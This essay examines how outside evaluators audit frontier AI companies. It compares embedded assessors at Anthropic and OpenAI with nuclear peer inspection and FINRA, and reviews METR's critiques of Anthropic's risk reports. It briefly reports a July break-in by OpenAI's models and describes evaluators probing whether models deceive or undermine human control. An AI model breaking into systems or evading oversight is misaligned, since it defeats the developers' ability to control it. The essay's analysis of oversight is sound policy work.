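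The evidence on payment applies only partly to AI. Many AI evaluators are nonprofits, and some refuse companies' money. AVERI took no payment for auditing Google DeepMind, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. However, even unpaid evaluators need the company's permission to see its models, and a research group whose reputation depends on that access could lose it by annoying the company.

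Repeat measurements are also harder for AI. Two engineers can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but there is no agreed unit for how likely a model is to deceive its developer. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra therefore argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should investigate like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies.

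### Nuclear operators who inspected each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, takes its title from the companies' belief that an accident at one plant could ruin the whole industry.

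The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to watch a plant's staff at work, and the teams include people from other companies' plants. It grades each plant and shares the grades at a private meeting of chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. Government regulation also became stricter after the Three Mile Island accident, so the drop can't be credited to INPO alone.

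At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, peer pressure from INPO became much harder to ignore once the government regulator had acted. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning account of its management, and the company's top executives left.

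Nuclear companies also had less reason to keep secrets from one another. Most sold electricity in their own territory, so a company lost no customers by showing a neighbour how it trained its operators. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and may regard a better way to train models as their most valuable secret. They do share some of the nuclear industry's fear, since the break-in by OpenAI's models in July increased the pressure for laws that would apply to all of them.

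### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Tests of finished models could not have caught that break-in, so Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues that outsiders need the same access as employees. According to its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model, such as whether the company monitors every place where staff use the model.

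Anthropic has come closest to this. On 15 October it announced that it had begun to give METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic"; Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. The company also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

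OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four assessors:

- Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, and whether OpenAI would notice if a model tried.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.
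- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and correct training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than auditing. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it looks like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help.

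The accord's auditors are harder to describe because the accord is one page long and leaves most of the terms to the companies. OpenAI says its four assessments are part of keeping its promises under the accord, and Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access. These evaluators may therefore be the auditors both companies promised to hire by 31 December. But the accord also covers controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks, while OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use.

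| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | Each company |
| Who pays | METR relies on donors; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs; OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer all assessors payment | Presumably the company that hires them |
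| What they can see | Internal tools and extensive private information | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessment | No minimum specified |
| What the company can remove | Non-public information, but METR can disclose that it did so | Confidential information; Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI | No rule specified |
| What follows a bad finding | METR can publish its conclusion, and Anthropic decides what to do | Assessors can publish within limits, and OpenAI decides what to do | A board committee is supposed to make the company act, with no penalty if it doesn't |

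In all three cases the company chooses its own examiner, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules. It also decides what to do about the findings.

### How much OpenAI's assessors can find out

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to staff. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answers that this kind of assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

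Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo Research that managers ignored a warning about a test. If the engineer isn't on a list of approved contacts, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Even then, Apollo can't publish what it learned unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential.

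Those rules would probably discourage the sort of employee who warned OpenAI's executives about its testing before the summer's break-in, because someone who fears punishment for criticising the company is unlikely to ask its permission first.

Transluce faces a different restriction. Under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can examine at least one model that only OpenAI's employees use, but they can't publish results about such models. If Transluce found that an internal model posed a danger like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, its unredacted report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public wouldn't learn the specifics until OpenAI chose to disclose them.

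The terms are still better than a year earlier, when OpenAI's sample contracts required assessors to get its written approval before publishing their research. Apart from those restrictions, Transluce now controls its own report, and it plans to list every request for access and whether OpenAI granted it. Apollo's agreement also bars OpenAI from removing material merely because it is unflattering. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the assessments but recognise that Altman hasn't yet kept his promise.

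### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some evidence of what outside evaluators can achieve. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

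METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR, an outsider with no legal power, had found a real error and weak reasoning in a document the company had already published.

The second round was more serious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

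Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in a private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading measures implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Nobody outside Anthropic could have made that comparison without access to the private report.

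However, readers couldn't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a respectable reason because publishing a faster way to build AI could make a dangerous race worse. But without that evidence, the public must largely trust METR's judgment, which Cotra had hoped to avoid. A government regulator could read the removed evidence without publishing it.

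If people have to trust METR, its independence matters a great deal. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's main defence is that it has twice published criticism of Anthropic's safety reports. It also doesn't need Anthropic as a customer, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

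Gyges also objects that evaluators like METR, however good their record, lack the power of the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Anthropic's chief executive compared them. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change what it does, and the bank can't dismiss them. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and it alone decides whether a finding should delay a model. METR's strongest response is to tell the public, which can still help persuade those with the power to act. According to NPR, its November report led some people to call for new laws against using AI to build more powerful AI.

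### A standards body like FINRA

An industry body could separate evaluators from the companies they examine. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body to set standards for testing frontier models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release.

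FINRA oversees securities firms with government backing, though it is a private nonprofit funded largely by those firms. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and an expelled firm generally can't go on dealing with the public.

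Even a private body supervised by the government may have too much power. In November 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokerages under SEC supervision, probably can't expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. Congress would face the same problem if it gave an AI standards body the power to block a model.

A body that copied FINRA's structure without the law behind it would have much less influence. If it found a company's new model unsafe a week before the planned release, the company could dispute the test, release the model anyway, or leave the body. The other members could criticise it, as nuclear executives criticised the owners of badly run plants, but no regulator could order a shutdown if that failed.

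A voluntary body could fix some of the faults that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the body could assign evaluators at random and have a second team repeat some of the work. No company could then choose a friendly evaluator or punish a strict one by hiring somebody else. This would require no new technology, but companies would have to give access to evaluators they hadn't chosen.

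Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the expertise and a strong motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them. They might learn valuable secrets too, which was mostly not a problem among nuclear companies because they served separate territories.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants agreed standards of measurement, a way to report failed checks to the people they affect, and a requirement to fix what evaluators find. A standards body could provide the standards and the reporting if its members cooperated, but requiring fixes takes somebody who can force an unwilling company to act. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI has backed, would let the government block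 a dangerous model.
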